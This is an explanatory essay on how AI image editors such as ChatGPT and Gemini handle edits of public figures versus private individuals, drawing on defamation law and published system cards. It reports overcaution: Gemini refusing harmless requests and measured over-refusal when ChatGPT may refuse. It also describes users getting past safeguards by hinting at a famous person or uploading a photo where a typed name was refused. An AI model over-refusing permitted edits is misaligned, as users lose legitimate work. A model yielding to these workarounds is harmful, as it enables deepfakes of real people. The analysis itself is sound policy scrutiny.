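# How AI photo-editing policies treat public figures and private individuals

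## Who counts as a public figure, and where an editing tool can apply a rule

AI photo editors alter a photograph that a user uploads, following an instruction in everyday language, such as to change the background, take off the coat or add a beard. Such a change is an upload edit, whereas text-only generation makes a picture from words alone. When the photograph shows a real person, the developer has to decide which edits the tool will refuse, and whether that should depend on who the person is. The usual distinction is between a public figure, someone widely known through office, fame or part in a public controversy, and a private individual, whom neither the public nor an image model is likely to recognise. American courts have used a similar distinction since the 1960s. Developers differ on whom they count as a public figure, and some try to avoid making the distinction.

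Suppose one user uploads a photo of a US senator on the Capitol steps and asks an AI editing tool to add handcuffs, and another user asks for the same edit to a photo of a neighbour in a driveway. The two edits are technically identical. Both produce a deepfake, a realistic AI-made or AI-altered image that falsely shows a real person, place or event.

A voter who believes that a senator took bribes can make the point with an edited picture of the senator under arrest, much as a newspaper cartoonist would, and other voters have reason to look at it. A similar picture of a neighbour rarely bears on any public question. The senator can also respond to the picture within the hour, through a press office and reporters who will print the denial.

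The January 2026 arrest of Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer in Minnesota, shows how much it matters to be able to reply to an altered image. Federal agents arrested her over a protest at a church, and the homeland security secretary posted a photo of the arrest showing her with a neutral expression. The White House then posted what looked like the same photo with tears running down her face, as CBS News reported in *White House posts an altered photo of Minnesota protester's arrest*. Levy Armstrong released more than seven minutes of her husband's video of the arrest, and she never appears to cry in it, according to Brook and Raza (2026) in *Minnesota activist released after she catches White House manipulating images*. She was able to reply with the help of the footage, a spokesperson and attention from the Associated Press.

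After a masked immigration agent shot Renee Good dead in Minneapolis, images spread online that seemed to show the agent unmasked, with a face that AI had invented. Posts attached the name Steve Grove to the face, and a real Steven Grove, who owns a gun shop in Springfield, Missouri, happens to resemble it. Grove told PolitiFact that he had never been to Minnesota (Tuquero, 2026, *Viral AI images spur false claims about ICE agent*). Meta removed his personal Facebook account during the episode and quickly rejected his appeal, so he responded from his shop's page. The AI Incident Database, in its *X image generation* entry, records alleged harassment of at least two uninvolved men. A faked image of a neighbour's arrest could do similar damage even if it reached only an employer and a few dozen people on the same street.

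Mass deception is the larger worry with the senator, especially when the news makes the picture plausible. After US forces captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, an image of soldiers in fatigues leading him away went viral. Tuquero (2026) found in *After Nicolás Maduro's capture, AI-generated images and videos go viral* that an X user had made it with AI. In authentic pictures, Maduro's escorts were not wearing fatigues. Few people stopped to check, presumably because Maduro really was in custody. A developer who fears deception most will therefore start by refusing requests to show the senator in handcuffs, while one who cares most about political speech and harassment will start with requests to show the neighbour in them.

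### The public figure in American defamation law

Two Supreme Court decisions about defamation, the publishing of falsehoods that damage a reputation, established most of what American lawyers mean by a public figure. The first case began with a full-page advertisement in the New York Times in March 1960 that sought donations for the civil rights movement and criticised the police in Montgomery, Alabama. It contained errors, including the number of times police had arrested Martin Luther King, which it gave as seven instead of four. The advertisement never named L. B. Sullivan, the elected city commissioner who supervised the police, but he sued and an Alabama jury awarded him $500,000.

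The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the award in *New York Times Co. v. Sullivan* (1964). It held that a public official cannot recover damages for a false statement about official conduct without proving "actual malice". This means that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was false, and it does not require spite. The justices reasoned that some error is inevitable in free debate, and that critics who risked ruinous damages for any factual error would also hold back true criticism.

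In 1967 the U.S. Supreme Court extended the standard to public figures outside government. In a 1971 case, some justices wanted to apply it to any report on a matter of public interest, whoever the report was about, but no opinion won more than three votes. The Court settled the matter in *Gertz v. Robert Welch, Inc.* (1974). Elmer Gertz was a Chicago lawyer who represented the family of a youth whom a policeman had killed. A magazine of the John Birch Society, a far-right group, called Gertz a "Leninist", accused him of framing the policeman and printed his photograph.

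The Court ruled that Gertz was a private individual and gave two reasons for treating private individuals differently. The first was that officials and public figures usually have much better access to the media, so they can contradict a lie, although the justices conceded in a footnote that a rebuttal rarely undoes the harm. The second, which the justices considered more important, was that people who seek office or push themselves into a controversy accept a risk of attack that a private person has not accepted.

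*Gertz* also divided public figures into categories. An all-purpose public figure is famous or influential enough to count as public in every context. A limited-purpose public figure has entered a particular controversy and counts as public only on that subject. The Court thought that people who become public figures through no act of their own must be "exceedingly rare". Gertz had published books and served as an officer of civic groups, but none of the prospective jurors had heard of him, and he had never discussed the case with the press. A state may let a private individual like Gertz win damages by proving negligence or another fault short of actual malice, but presumed or punitive damages still require proof of actual malice.

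The limited-purpose category is the hardest to apply in photo editing. A senator is a public figure in any photograph, but the organiser of a protest may be a public figure in a picture of the march and a private individual in a picture from the beach, even though the face is the same.

The law also protects the senator less than the neighbour, so a tool that refuses all edits of senators but freely edits neighbours reverses the legal order. A developer can have good reasons for this. Courts compensate a person for damage to their reputation after publication, whereas a developer acts before the picture exists and may be concerned mainly with the people it could fool. The actual malice rule also protects someone who fakes a photograph less than a reporter who makes a mistake, because a user who asks for handcuffs on the senator knows that no arrest took place. If that user passes the picture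 off as real, they almost certainly know they are publishing something false. The harder question is whether viewers would take the picture as fact, which is a matter for parody law. People who repost the picture in good faith have more protection.

On June 29, 2026, the Court declined to hear a case that asked it to overrule *Sullivan*, leaving the actual malice standard in place. Thomas (2026), dissenting with Justice Gorsuch in *Dershowitz v. Cable News Network, Inc.*, argued that the rule has no basis in the Constitution's text or history. CBS News reports in *Supreme Court turns away Alan Dershowitz's defamation case against CNN* that no other justice has shown interest in reconsidering it. Trial judges still disagree about what recklessness means. In November 2026, a Florida judge let part of President Trump's suit against the New York Times proceed, reasoning that writers who allege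 complex tax crimes without a qualified expert's explicit opinion already have reason to doubt their own claims. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, in *Did A Florida Federal Court Turn The Actual Malice Standard On Its Head?* (2026), considers that reasoning hard to reconcile with Supreme Court precedent.

### People the categories fit badly

Courts can easily classify a local councillor as a public official. Sullivan held an elected city post, and the justices expected elected commissioners to put up with criticism as judges must, regardless of how many people knew their faces. The Court did not count Gertz as an official, although he had served unpaid on housing committees appointed by Chicago's mayor. The councillor is harder for an image tool to classify, because the model's training data will probably contain few labelled photographs of a small-town politician. The model is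 therefore not much more likely to recognise the councillor than a private individual.

Courts also have trouble classifying people who go viral once. In a 2021 dissent (reprinted by The Volokh Conspiracy in *Justices Thomas and Gorsuch Criticize New York Times v. Sullivan*), Justice Gorsuch warned that private citizens can now become public figures "on social media overnight". In one of his examples, a Tennessee court had classed a man in the jet-ski business as a limited-purpose public figure, partly because he advertised in an online jet-ski forum. *The Dark Side of "Going Viral"* (Oates, 2020) raises the same difficulty with Nick Sandmann, a Kentucky high-school student whom several large news outlets wrongly portrayed as the instigator of a 2019 confrontation in Washington.

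In a more recent case, by contrast, the court did not accept that the plaintiff was a public figure. The New York Times had wrongly placed Kai Spears, a University of Alabama basketball player, at the scene of a fatal shooting, and it argued that playing for a nationally prominent team made him a public figure. Because the court disagreed, Spears needed to prove only negligence, as Mondaq's *Lessons From Kai Spears v. The New York Times Co.* explains. The jury found actual malice anyway, and in August 2026 it awarded him $9.25 million, a sum reported in the Associated Press's *New York Times correction over a college basketball player wrongly named* (2026). Fame of this sort is hard for a developer to keep up with, because an unknown face can be all over the news within days, long before any new training data include it, and that is when people most want to edit the photograph.

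A model may well have learned the face of a celebrity's child from press pictures, even though the child never sought attention. Both reasons in *Gertz* favour treating the child as private, except that a famous parent can reply on the child's behalf. Strasser (2013), a law review article on defamation, devotes a separate part to involuntary public-figure status based on family relationships. A developer can avoid the question of the child's status by making apparent age a separate ground for refusal.

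Dead people cannot rebut a false image, and under the usual American rule nobody can sue for defaming them. Federal agents killed Alex Pretti, a Minneapolis resident, in January 2026. Within days an image was circulating that showed him holding a gun while agents pinned him down. Briceño (2026) showed in *Social media users spread AI-manipulated image of Alex Pretti holding gun* that he had been holding a phone and that someone had altered the picture with Google's Gemini. The edit bore on whether the shooting was justified. Relatives may have a claim in states where the right of publicity, which covers commercial use of a person's name and likeness (recognisable appearance, chiefly the face), outlasts death, but a post like this one is not made to sell anything.

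### Rules by status and rules by content

A status rule, such as a ban on editing images of election candidates, depends on who is pictured. A content rule, such as a ban on sexualised edits or invented arrests, depends on what the image shows, whoever is in it. A status rule covering politicians would block an edit that puts a senator in handcuffs but allow the same edit of a neighbour. A content rule against invented arrests would block both edits, along with a voter's cartoon of an invented arrest.

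The justices in *Gertz* faced a similar choice. In 1971, some of them had favoured a test based on the subject of the publication. The majority in *Gertz* rejected that test partly because judges would have had to decide, case by case, which subjects concern the public. A test based on the person's status seemed more manageable. Justice Blackmun, who supplied the fifth vote, saw "some illogic" in dropping the older test and joined mainly to settle the law. Status still took work to establish. The trial judge ruled on it only after hearing all the evidence, which an image tool can't do in the few seconds it has.

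Developers can also let people decide whether a tool may depict them. With an opt-out list, the tool may depict anyone except those who have asked not to be depicted. Under an opt-in, it may depict only people who have given permission. In both cases, the developer doesn't have to rank people by importance. That was part of the appeal for Joanne Jang, then head of model behaviour at OpenAI, who wrote in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (2025) that the company did not want to be the arbiter of who is "important enough".

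To opt out, a person has to know that the tool exists and act before anyone misuses it. A senator has staff for that, but the neighbour probably won't hear of the tool until an edited picture turns up. An opt-in protects the neighbour without the neighbour having to do anything, but it also lets the senator block ridicule.

### Four points at which a tool can refuse

An editing tool has to apply each of these rules at some point in its process. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, a safety document for one of its image products, lists four such points: the written request, the uploaded photo, the request and photo analysed together, and the finished image. When OpenAI tried to provoke violations, 1.09% of the prompts given to one of the two new models produced a forbidden image that the checks would have missed. OpenAI reports its results by type of content, such as sexual, violent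 or political, but not separately for public figures and private individuals.

The written request is the easiest thing to check, and a name in it is the best clue to status that a tool is likely to get. Software can instantly compare a typed name with a list, but people can share a name. Besides the gun-shop owner, there is a Steve Grove who publishes the Minnesota Star Tribune, and that newspaper also had to deny any link to the agent. Users can also leave the name out, as in "Put this man in handcuffs," which fully describes the edit without identifying the man.

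An uploaded photo contains a face and may also show a uniform, a caption or a podium with a seal on it. To identify someone from their face, the system needs something to compare it with, either associations the model learned in training or reference photographs the developer keeps. Both work best for famous people. A failed match is weak evidence that someone is a private individual, because a councillor and a stranger who went viral this week come back as unknown, just as a neighbour does. A reference library that covered everyone would close this gap, but it would be a face-recognition database of the whole population. Recognising the person in the photo also can't establish whether they agreed to the edit or uploaded the photo themselves.

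Some requests seem harmless until the system considers them with the photo. "Make her cry" is an ordinary instruction for a film still, but applied to a news photograph of a real arrest, it produces an image like the one the White House posted. "Remove the mask" is similar. Checking the request and photo together can also reveal clues to identity that neither gives alone, such as the words "my neighbour" with a snapshot of a driveway, or a typed name that does not match a well-known face. This is the best point to judge an edit's purpose, though it depends on the system interpreting both the request and the photo correctly.

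A check on the finished image can catch what the model added unasked. When users asked xAI's chatbot Grok to unmask the agent in Minneapolis, the request named nobody and the photo showed hardly any face, so the only face to check was the fictional one in the output. Experts had warned against trying this. *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* (NPR, 2026) quotes one who said that AI enhancement tends to "hallucinate facial details". A check on the output could have flagged an invented face on a real officer, which is a matter of content, but it could hardly have flagged the face's resemblance to a shopkeeper in Missouri. Content is easiest to check at this last stage because the handcuffs or the gun are visible in the image. However, the check still comes before the user writes a caption, which may determine whether the image of the senator in handcuffs is a joke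 or a hoax.

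## OpenAI's opt-out list for people its image tools can depict

Until March 2025, OpenAI tried to stop its image tools from depicting public figures. For photos users uploaded, it instead required the consent of the person pictured. When the company dropped its ban on public figures, it gave them the same safeguards as people in uploaded photos and let them opt out of being depicted.

### The ban in DALL·E

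OpenAI's 2022 image model, DALL·E 2, at first rejected any upload that contained a realistic face and any attempt to imitate a politician or celebrity, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI lets DALL-E users upload and edit people's faces* (2022). That September, the company began to accept real faces. Users had asked to try out hairstyles on themselves and change the backgrounds of family photos, and a reconstructive surgeon had used the tool to help patients picture their results. Gizmodo (2022) reported that users still needed the consent of anyone in the photo, and that OpenAI had strengthened its filters against sexual, violent and political content. The consent rule made no distinction between public figures and private individuals. OpenAI had no obvious way to check for consent, so the filters probably prevented more misuse than the rule did.

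DALL·E 3, which followed in October 2023, made pictures from text alone. In an early trial with more than 100,000 requests, about 3,500 images contained public figures. Users had not always asked for them by name, and a request for "a famous pop-star" could produce one. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes several countermeasures. ChatGPT, which passed users' requests to the image model, refused some of them. Its instructions, which The Decoder published, included a rule against creating images of "politicians or other public figures". OpenAI also kept a blocklist of names, and ChatGPT rewrote requests to remove names. A request for Kim Jong-un playing the ukulele on a Hawaiian beach became one for "a political leader" doing the same, and a request for LeBron James as a jockey became one for a professional basketball player. A classifier (a program that sorts images into categories)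 then checked the finished picture for public figures.

OpenAI tested these measures with 500 artificial requests for public figures. None of the resulting images showed one, compared with 2.5% for the early version. It then tested 500 requests from the trial that had seemed likely to produce public figures. About 0.7% still did, ChatGPT refused 33.8%, the image system refused another 29.0%, and the rest produced images without a public figure. To score the results, OpenAI had GPT-4 identify the faces and had people review its answers, so the company already had a model that could name at least some famous faces.

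Testers found that they could still get around the ban by hinting at a well-known person's identity instead of giving the name. The ban also blocked a lot of harmless speech, since anyone who asked for a cartoon of Kim Jong-un got one of an anonymous politician instead.

### What changed in March 2025

On March 25, 2025, OpenAI built image generation into GPT-4o, then one of ChatGPT's main models. Users could now upload a photo and have the model transform it. OpenAI announced in its *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) that it would no longer block images of adult public figures. It would instead apply the safeguards it was using for edits to realistic photos of people, and public figures could opt out of being depicted.

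Those safeguards mostly aim to block certain content, whoever is in the picture, including erotic images and sexual deepfakes, hateful imagery, some graphic violence and instructions for crimes. OpenAI also still barred realistic images of public figures under 18. The safeguards don't plainly cover a fake image of, for example, a senator in handcuffs, although OpenAI separately forbids users to mislead people with its images. The company hoped the change would allow educational, historical, satirical and political uses that the old ban had prevented. The software developer Simon Willison called the new policy much more permissive than the one for DALL·E.

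Joanne Jang set out the reasoning that week in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*. Jang did not want staff to judge who was "important enough", and wanted the same policies to apply to everyone regardless of "status". The opt-out list would let anyone the models could depict decide for themselves. Jang also argued against refusals more generally, because people who write rules for a new tool can easily imagine the worst thing a user might do with it but rarely count the jokes and useful pictures that a ban prevents. Earlier models had refused to make a person in a photo look heavier, for example, which implied that there was something offensive about being heavy.

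The argument about staff has some force, because somebody at OpenAI had to choose the names on DALL·E 3's blocklist, and any such list will include a few people who barely qualify and leave out others who do. However, the model still separates people by fame in a cruder way, since it can draw a senator from a name but can't do the same for most private individuals.

Critics were more concerned about who would use the list. Three days after the launch, Chris Smith asked in BGR's *ChatGPT celebrity deepfakes are going viral* (2025), "Where? How? Where is the list?" He questioned why OpenAI had not announced the list before releasing the tool, since users were already making pictures of celebrities who might object. Two weeks later, Kieran Lindsay observed in a commentary for the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) that politicians seemed either to have decided against opting out or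 not to know that they could.

Private individuals were even less likely to know about the opt-out list, though they can be targets too. Lindsay also noted that the White House had posted a picture of a crying woman in an official's custody, drawn in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli. Entertainers, by contrast, have agents to help them. When OpenAI later launched its video app Sora, some talent agencies sent opt-out notices for their clients, according to TheWrap's *Protecting Your Likeness From AI*.

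Private individuals hardly need the list when images are generated from text alone, because typing their names will not produce their faces. That answer to the critics fails when users upload photos to edit. PetaPixel's *I Turned Jordan Drake Into a Knight Using ChatGPT's New Image Model* (2026) explains that ChatGPT uses an uploaded photo much as it uses words, as a prompt from which it makes a new image. The photo therefore gives the model a private individual's face to draw. Results vary. When PetaPixel's writer asked the September 2026 version to turn a colleague into a knight, the first picture looked little like him, but a second attempt at an edit produced an unnerving resemblance.

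The list can also block political satire, which OpenAI wanted to allow. OpenAI describes no exception for people in office, so a senator who opted out could stop people from using ChatGPT to make a cartoon that any newspaper could print.

### How to opt out, and whether a private individual can

By July 2025, OpenAI had an opt-out form. *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025) links to it and invites "public figures" who do not want the tool to depict them to get in touch, but does not define the term. Jang had offered the list to a wider group, anyone the models can depict, and a reader had asked in the comments on the essay about opt-outs for "normal" figures. A private individual could presumably fill in the form, but OpenAI does not promise on that page to act on it.

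The same page protects the neighbour differently, by forbidding users to edit an image of any real individual without that person's explicit consent. Read literally, the page oddly lets a user type the senator's name and ask for a clown nose, but not upload a photo of the senator and ask for the same nose. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, are narrower. They forbid using a person's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity", which would allow the clown nose and rule out realistic handcuffs. Both are rules for users, and neither specifies how OpenAI would find out that consent was missing.

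OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT* explains that anyone, with or without an account, can also make a privacy request to keep certain personal information out of ChatGPT's responses. The applicant supplies proof of identity, reasons and links to chats in which the information appears. Reviewers then weigh privacy against free expression and the public interest. One factor is whether the applicant is a private individual or has a public role, so OpenAI's staff make the kind of judgement here that Jang wanted to avoid for images.

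The privacy process would work poorly for an edited photograph. OpenAI does not mention image generation in the instructions for this process, and the neighbour is unlikely to have a link to the chat in which someone else made the picture.

The remaining option is to report the image afterwards. Chan Park, OpenAI's head of policy for the US and Canada, pointed to a public reporting form in a letter about nonconsensual intimate imagery, which means sexual or nude images made or shared without the subject's consent. Users who break the rules can lose access to OpenAI's services. In the 2025 addendum, OpenAI conceded that some bullying would be apparent only to its intended victim. A picture of the neighbour outside a particular house, for example, might pass any automated check and still be a threat. The addendum directed people to OpenAI's help centre.

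OpenAI has disclosed very little about the list. The addendum and the two main system cards of 2026 don't give the number of people who have opted out or the number of requests the company has turned down. OpenAI also doesn't explain in them how its tools recognise a listed person, or whether an opt-out covers edits to uploaded photos as well as text-only generation. A name filter like the one in DALL·E 3 would be the simplest way to enforce the list, but it would not identify a listed person in an uploaded photo with no name attached.

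### A classifier that sorts uploads by age

According to the addendum, OpenAI ran every uploaded photo through a classifier adapted from one it had built to detect under-18s in Sora. The classifier labels each image as showing no photorealistic person, a photorealistic adult or a photorealistic child. A photo that shows both an adult and a child gets the child label. At launch, ChatGPT would not edit realistic photos of children.

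The classifier labels both a senator and a private individual as photorealistic adults, because fame is not one of its criteria. A celebrity's child gets the same protection as any other child. This protection also prevents a mother from brightening a photo of herself with her own baby.

OpenAI tested the classifier on close to 4,000 images, about half of which contained a photorealistic person. The classifier correctly labelled about 713 of the 919 adults as adults, a recall of 0.776. It must have labelled most of the other 206 as children, because it detected 99% of photorealistic people of any age and so missed only about 20. Roughly 185 adults or more, about one in five of those in the test, would therefore have been labelled as children and unable to edit their own photo.

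The classifier missed about 33 of the 1,113 children in the test, a recall of 0.97. OpenAI deliberately had it treat borderline cases as children, so only 80% of the images it labelled as children were photographs of children. That share may well be lower in everyday use, because more than half of the people in the test were children, and users probably upload far more pictures of adults.

This is a sensible tradeoff if the main fear is a sexualised picture of a child, and the downside falls mostly on young-looking adults, famous or not. But the classifier can't help an adult who has opted out, because it doesn't identify people.

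### Safety and over-refusal in the 2025 tests

OpenAI also measured how well its safeguards worked together. Outside testers tried to get forbidden images out of the system, and the company turned thousands of their conversations into an automated test. It also tested the safeguards on thousands of synthetic conversations, some with uploaded images, and on written prompts that reflected real-world use.

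Each test had two scores from 0 to 1. The safety score falls when the system produces a forbidden image, and the other falls with over-refusal, which means refusing a request that the developer's policy allows. OpenAI ran each test twice, first with only the filters on prompts and finished images, then with ChatGPT also able to refuse before image generation began.

| Source of prompts | ChatGPT free to refuse? | Safety score | Score for avoiding over-refusal |
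|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testers | No | 0.955 | 0.941 |
| Outside testers | Yes | 0.971 | 0.856 |
| Artificial conversations | No | 0.969 | 0.899 |
| Artificial conversations | Yes | 0.975 | 0.830 |
| Real-world scenarios | No | 0.929 | 0.996 |
| Real-world scenarios | Yes | 0.932 | 0.993 |

Letting ChatGPT refuse requests made the system slightly safer but considerably more likely to block acceptable ones. On the outside testers' prompts, the safety score rose by 1.6 percentage points, while the score for avoiding over-refusal fell by 8.5. The latter fell further for violent, abusive or hateful imagery, from 0.917 to 0.795. That category matters for political satire as well as harassment, because a filter can have difficulty distinguishing a savage cartoon from a cruel picture of a neighbour.

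The results for real-world prompts are more reassuring about over-refusal, because hardly any allowed requests were refused in either run. But none of these prompts included an uploaded photo, so they don't establish how often ChatGPT wrongly refused an ordinary edit to a picture of a person.

OpenAI did not publish a separate score for public figures. In 2023 it had counted how many got past its ban on depicting them, but that test no longer applied once it lifted the ban. It could have measured how reliably the system respected the opt-out list, but it reported no results for this.

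### What matching faces against the list would involve

OpenAI could apply the list to uploads without names by comparing every uploaded face with reference photos of the people who have opted out. The company has not disclosed doing this, and the figures in the following example are hypothetical, but the scale is realistic. Users make more than 3 billion images a week with OpenAI's image tools, or about 430 million a day, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026).

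Suppose that 10,000 people have opted out, and that users upload 50 million photos a day, each showing one face. Suppose also that when the software compares two different people, it wrongly declares a match once in 10 million comparisons. That sounds very accurate, but the software has to compare each upload with all 10,000 faces on the list, so the chance of a false match somewhere on the list is about 1 in 1,000. The expected number of wrong refusals is then:

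50,000,000 uploads × 10,000 listed faces × 0.0000001 = 50,000 a day

Suppose 50,000 of the day's uploads show someone on the list and the software recognises 90% of them. It would correctly refuse 45,000 edits and wrongly refuse about 50,000, so more than half of its refusals would be mistakes.

The number of false matches grows with the list, which is a problem for anyone who wants to open it to private individuals. If a million people joined, nearly one upload in ten would produce a false match, or about 4.8 million a day. OpenAI could require a closer resemblance for a match, but the software would then miss more of the people on the list, especially in blurred photos or at odd angles. Some people would also be wrongly matched far more often than others. A listed actor's brother, or a stranger who looked like the actor, might be refused every time they tried to edit a holiday photo.

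YouTube already offers likeness detection to some of its video creators. According to Biometric Update, a creator who finds a video that uses their likeness without permission can send YouTube a removal request for review. A false match there takes a moment of the creator's attention, whereas one in an editing tool that refuses automatically prevents an innocent user from getting the picture, and the user may never learn why.

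The list also raises privacy problems. To join it, people, including private individuals, would have to give OpenAI a reference photo of their face and probably proof of identity. The software would also have to measure the faces of everyone else in uploaded photos to check whether they were on the list, and those people, unlike the ones who joined, would not have agreed to it. A leak of facial data would be hard to repair, because people can't change their faces as they can a password. OpenAI itself forbids customers to use its services for facial recognition databases without the consent of the people in them.

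A smaller system might still be worthwhile. If it covered only a few hundred people at high risk of impersonation, the same error rate would cause at most a few thousand wrong refusals a day, and OpenAI could have staff review appeals. But it would mainly serve the famous, and someone at OpenAI would again have to decide who was important enough to include.

### The 2026 system cards

OpenAI's later documents focus on what an image shows. The *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card*, published on April 21, 2026, warns that the model's greater realism could allow more convincing deepfakes of real people, including political and sexual ones. OpenAI tested the safeguards with prompts it wrote to provoke violations. An automated grader judged that 685 of the 3,112 resulting images broke the rules. The prompt and image filters together caught all but 27 of those.

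The image filter was more useful than the prompt filter. On its own, it would have caught 598 of the 685 images, while the prompt filter would have caught 529, including only 60 that the image filter missed. This fits the earlier examples of requests whose wording looks innocent. In a slower mode, where the model reasons before drawing, 6.7% of images broke the rules, compared with 22.0% in the faster mode. OpenAI had trained the slower mode to turn a forbidden request into an acceptable picture. But the filters missed a larger share of the violations that remained, so in both modes just under 1% of all images broke the rules and went undetected.

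ChatGPT Images 2.5 followed in September 2026 with two models, Sunburst and Flare. PCQuest's *OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.5 tackles a major frustration with AI image editing* (2026) describes Sunburst as more precise and Flare as faster. With this release, OpenAI added the joint check of photo and request to its list of safeguards. For upload edits, this improves on the 2025 classifier, which looked at the photo alone and could report only that it showed an adult. OpenAI has not published a separate result for the new step, so its contribution is unknown.

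Sunburst had the 1.09% failure rate mentioned earlier, on prompts meant to provoke violations. On the same prompts, the rate was 1.41% for Flare and 1.64% for Images 2.0. OpenAI acknowledges that none of these improvements is statistically significant, so they could be due to chance. The figures also cannot be compared with those from April. In the April test, missed images made up 0.87% of the total for Images 2.0, about half the rate OpenAI reported for the same product in September, so the two tests must have differed in some way.

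OpenAI also broke the September results down by type of content. The share of political prompts that produced a forbidden image fell from 1.06% for Images 2.0 to 0.35% for Sunburst. The published percentages fit a set of 282 political prompts, in which case the number of forbidden images fell only from three to one. Sunburst answered 90.4% of the political prompts with a picture that OpenAI considered safe, and the filters blocked 9.2%. It answered only 10.4% of the sexual prompts safely, and the filters blocked 89.1%. The political results don't show whether the tool allows legitimate satire, because every prompt in the test was an attempt to break the rules. Unlike the 2025 addendum, neither card gives a score for over-refusal.

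The row closest to the example of the neighbour in handcuffs is called "other". It includes fabricated or compromising depictions of real people, along with religious figures, religious satire, attempts to trick the safeguards and requests based on images. Its failure rate was 2.08% for Images 2.0 and 1.64% for Sunburst. Readers can't tell how many of those failures involved a real person's photograph, or who the people were.

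No row in either card separates public figures from private individuals. This is consistent with Jang's wish for equal rules, but equal rules can still protect people unequally. The filters might block a fake arrest of a senator as political but allow the same fake of a neighbour, or refuse harmless jokes about the senator but allow them about the neighbour. OpenAI could test for this by running the same edits on photographs of well-known and unknown people and publishing the results for each group, without keeping a list of who is important. It released a newer version, Images 2.6, on November 4, 2026.

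## Google's Gemini: refusing a name but accepting a photograph

OpenAI explained why it wanted the same rules for everyone, but Google has published very little about how its chatbot Gemini should treat public figures. Gemini has often refused to depict them, at least when a user typed their names. That restriction became harder to enforce in August 2025, when Google added an editor designed to keep the face in an uploaded photograph recognisable.

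### From refusing to edit faces to preserving them

Magic Editor, an earlier Google tool on Pixel 8 phones, protected public figures and private individuals equally. It showed an error message when users tried to alter a face, another part of the body or an identity card, according to Biometric Update's *Google explains its restriction on biometric ID editing*. The restriction also stopped people from altering their own faces.

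In February 2024, Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people from text alone after it produced inaccurate historical pictures. Google admitted that the model had also become "way more cautious than we intended" and was refusing harmless requests. Google began restoring images of people that August with a new model, Imagen 3, but announced in *New in Gemini* that it would not allow "photorealistic, identifiable individuals". As written, the rule covered everyone, though in text-only generation it mattered mainly for famous people.

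The editor that Google released on August 26, 2025, nicknamed Nano Banana, had almost the opposite aim. In *Image editing in Gemini just got a major upgrade*, Sharon and Brichtova (2025), two Google managers, explained that a picture of a friend that is "close but not quite the same" feels wrong, so Gemini would keep a person's look while changing their clothes, hairstyle or surroundings. They wrote about users and their friends, families and pets, but did not mention public figures. Such a tool is useful because it makes photorealistic images of identifiable people. Google could keep its 2024 rule for famous people only if the software could recognize their faces.

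When the photography journalist Hillary Grigonis tested Gemini in September 2025, it refused a written request that named President Trump, replying that it could not create images of recognisable people. When she uploaded the president's official portrait instead, it quickly produced a recognisable fake. The next day it refused the same upload, although some later attempts succeeded. Digital Camera World's *Google’s AI refuses to generate deepfakes… unless you give it a photo* reports that Google had not yet replied to questions, so Grigonis could not tell whether the company had begun to fix the problem or the first result was a fluke. One person's test with one famous face is limited evidence, but it suggests that Google was then enforcing the rule more reliably on text than on photographs.

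### Why a face is harder to filter than a name

In its documentation, Google Cloud, the division that sells outside developers access to Google's models, lists a "Celebrity" filter category with one error code for written prompts and another for finished images. The list has no separate code for uploaded photos, but *Responsible AI and usage guidelines for Imagen* confirms that Google screens them for the Imagen models. For the video model Veo, Google Cloud gives a sample error message in which an uploaded image triggers the celebrity code. Google therefore has software that can detect some famous faces in photographs, though these pages don't reveal whose.

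A filter can flag a name from the text alone, whereas recognising a face usually depends on what the model learned in training. The training data may contain thousands of pictures of a senator captioned with their name, but only a handful of a neighbour, mostly without a name, which is too little for the model to learn from.

In *NAMESAKES*, Alper, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) measured how closely this learning follows fame. They chose 1,269 people with English Wikipedia articles, from superstars to the fairly obscure, and used page views as a measure of fame. They had four openly available image models draw each person four times from the name alone. Face-recognition software converted each face into a list of numbers and calculated how similar the four drawings were, on average, to a real photograph.

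More famous people generally got better likenesses, but the correlation was only moderate, between 0.36 and 0.53 depending on the model. Fame accounted for roughly 13% to 28% of the variation in likeness (the square of the correlation), so some lesser-known people must have got better likenesses than some well-known ones.

The researchers also tested a way to tell whether a model has learned a face without checking its output against a photograph. If a model has learned someone's face, the four pictures it generates of them tend to resemble one another, whereas for an unfamiliar name it produces a different face each time. The researchers paired every real name with a similar invented one, such as "Jolie Fuster" for Jodie Foster. Among the more famous half of the list, the method distinguished real names from invented ones with about 90% accuracy on the best of the four models. Among the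 least famous tenth, it did little better than guessing, even though those people were prominent enough to have Wikipedia articles, unlike a typical neighbour.

An upload filter has to recognize a person from a photograph, which is the reverse of drawing a face from a name, and harder. *VLMs Need Words* (2026) describes a small test in which InternVL3.5, an openly available model, had to name the person in a photograph. The model identified Barack Obama and Donald Trump in all four photos of each, Cristiano Ronaldo in one of four and Lionel Messi in none, twice mistaking Messi for Ronaldo. It also failed on all eight photos of two members of BTS, a South Korean band with a huge following. Google's models may well do much better, but the errors show that a particular model can fail to recognize someone famous to hundreds of millions of people.

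Nano Banana 2 may not recognize people who became famous recently. Google released it in February 2026, but its knowledge cutoff is January 2025, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026), the model's safety and performance summary. A separate face filter could be more up to date.

### Famous and unknown faces compared

In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 3 Pro Image ten photographs of public figures and ten AI-generated faces, and asked for the same harmless leisure scene each time. The model refused all ten requests involving public figures and accepted all ten involving AI-generated faces.

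The public figures were three politicians, two technology executives and five entertainers, so the refusals were not limited to politics. Because the scene was the same for everyone, its content can't explain the difference either. The model, better known as Nano Banana Pro, was in effect applying a rule based on whether the person was a public figure.

The test was small. If the model refused only 75% of such photographs, ten refusals in a row would occur about once in 18 attempts. The ten were also among the most photographed people in the world, so the result reveals little about a local councillor or someone who went viral last week. An AI-generated face is also an imperfect substitute for a private individual, because a real person might look like a film star. The model refused these photographs but failed in other ways. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, got Nano Banana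 Pro to illustrate false political claims.

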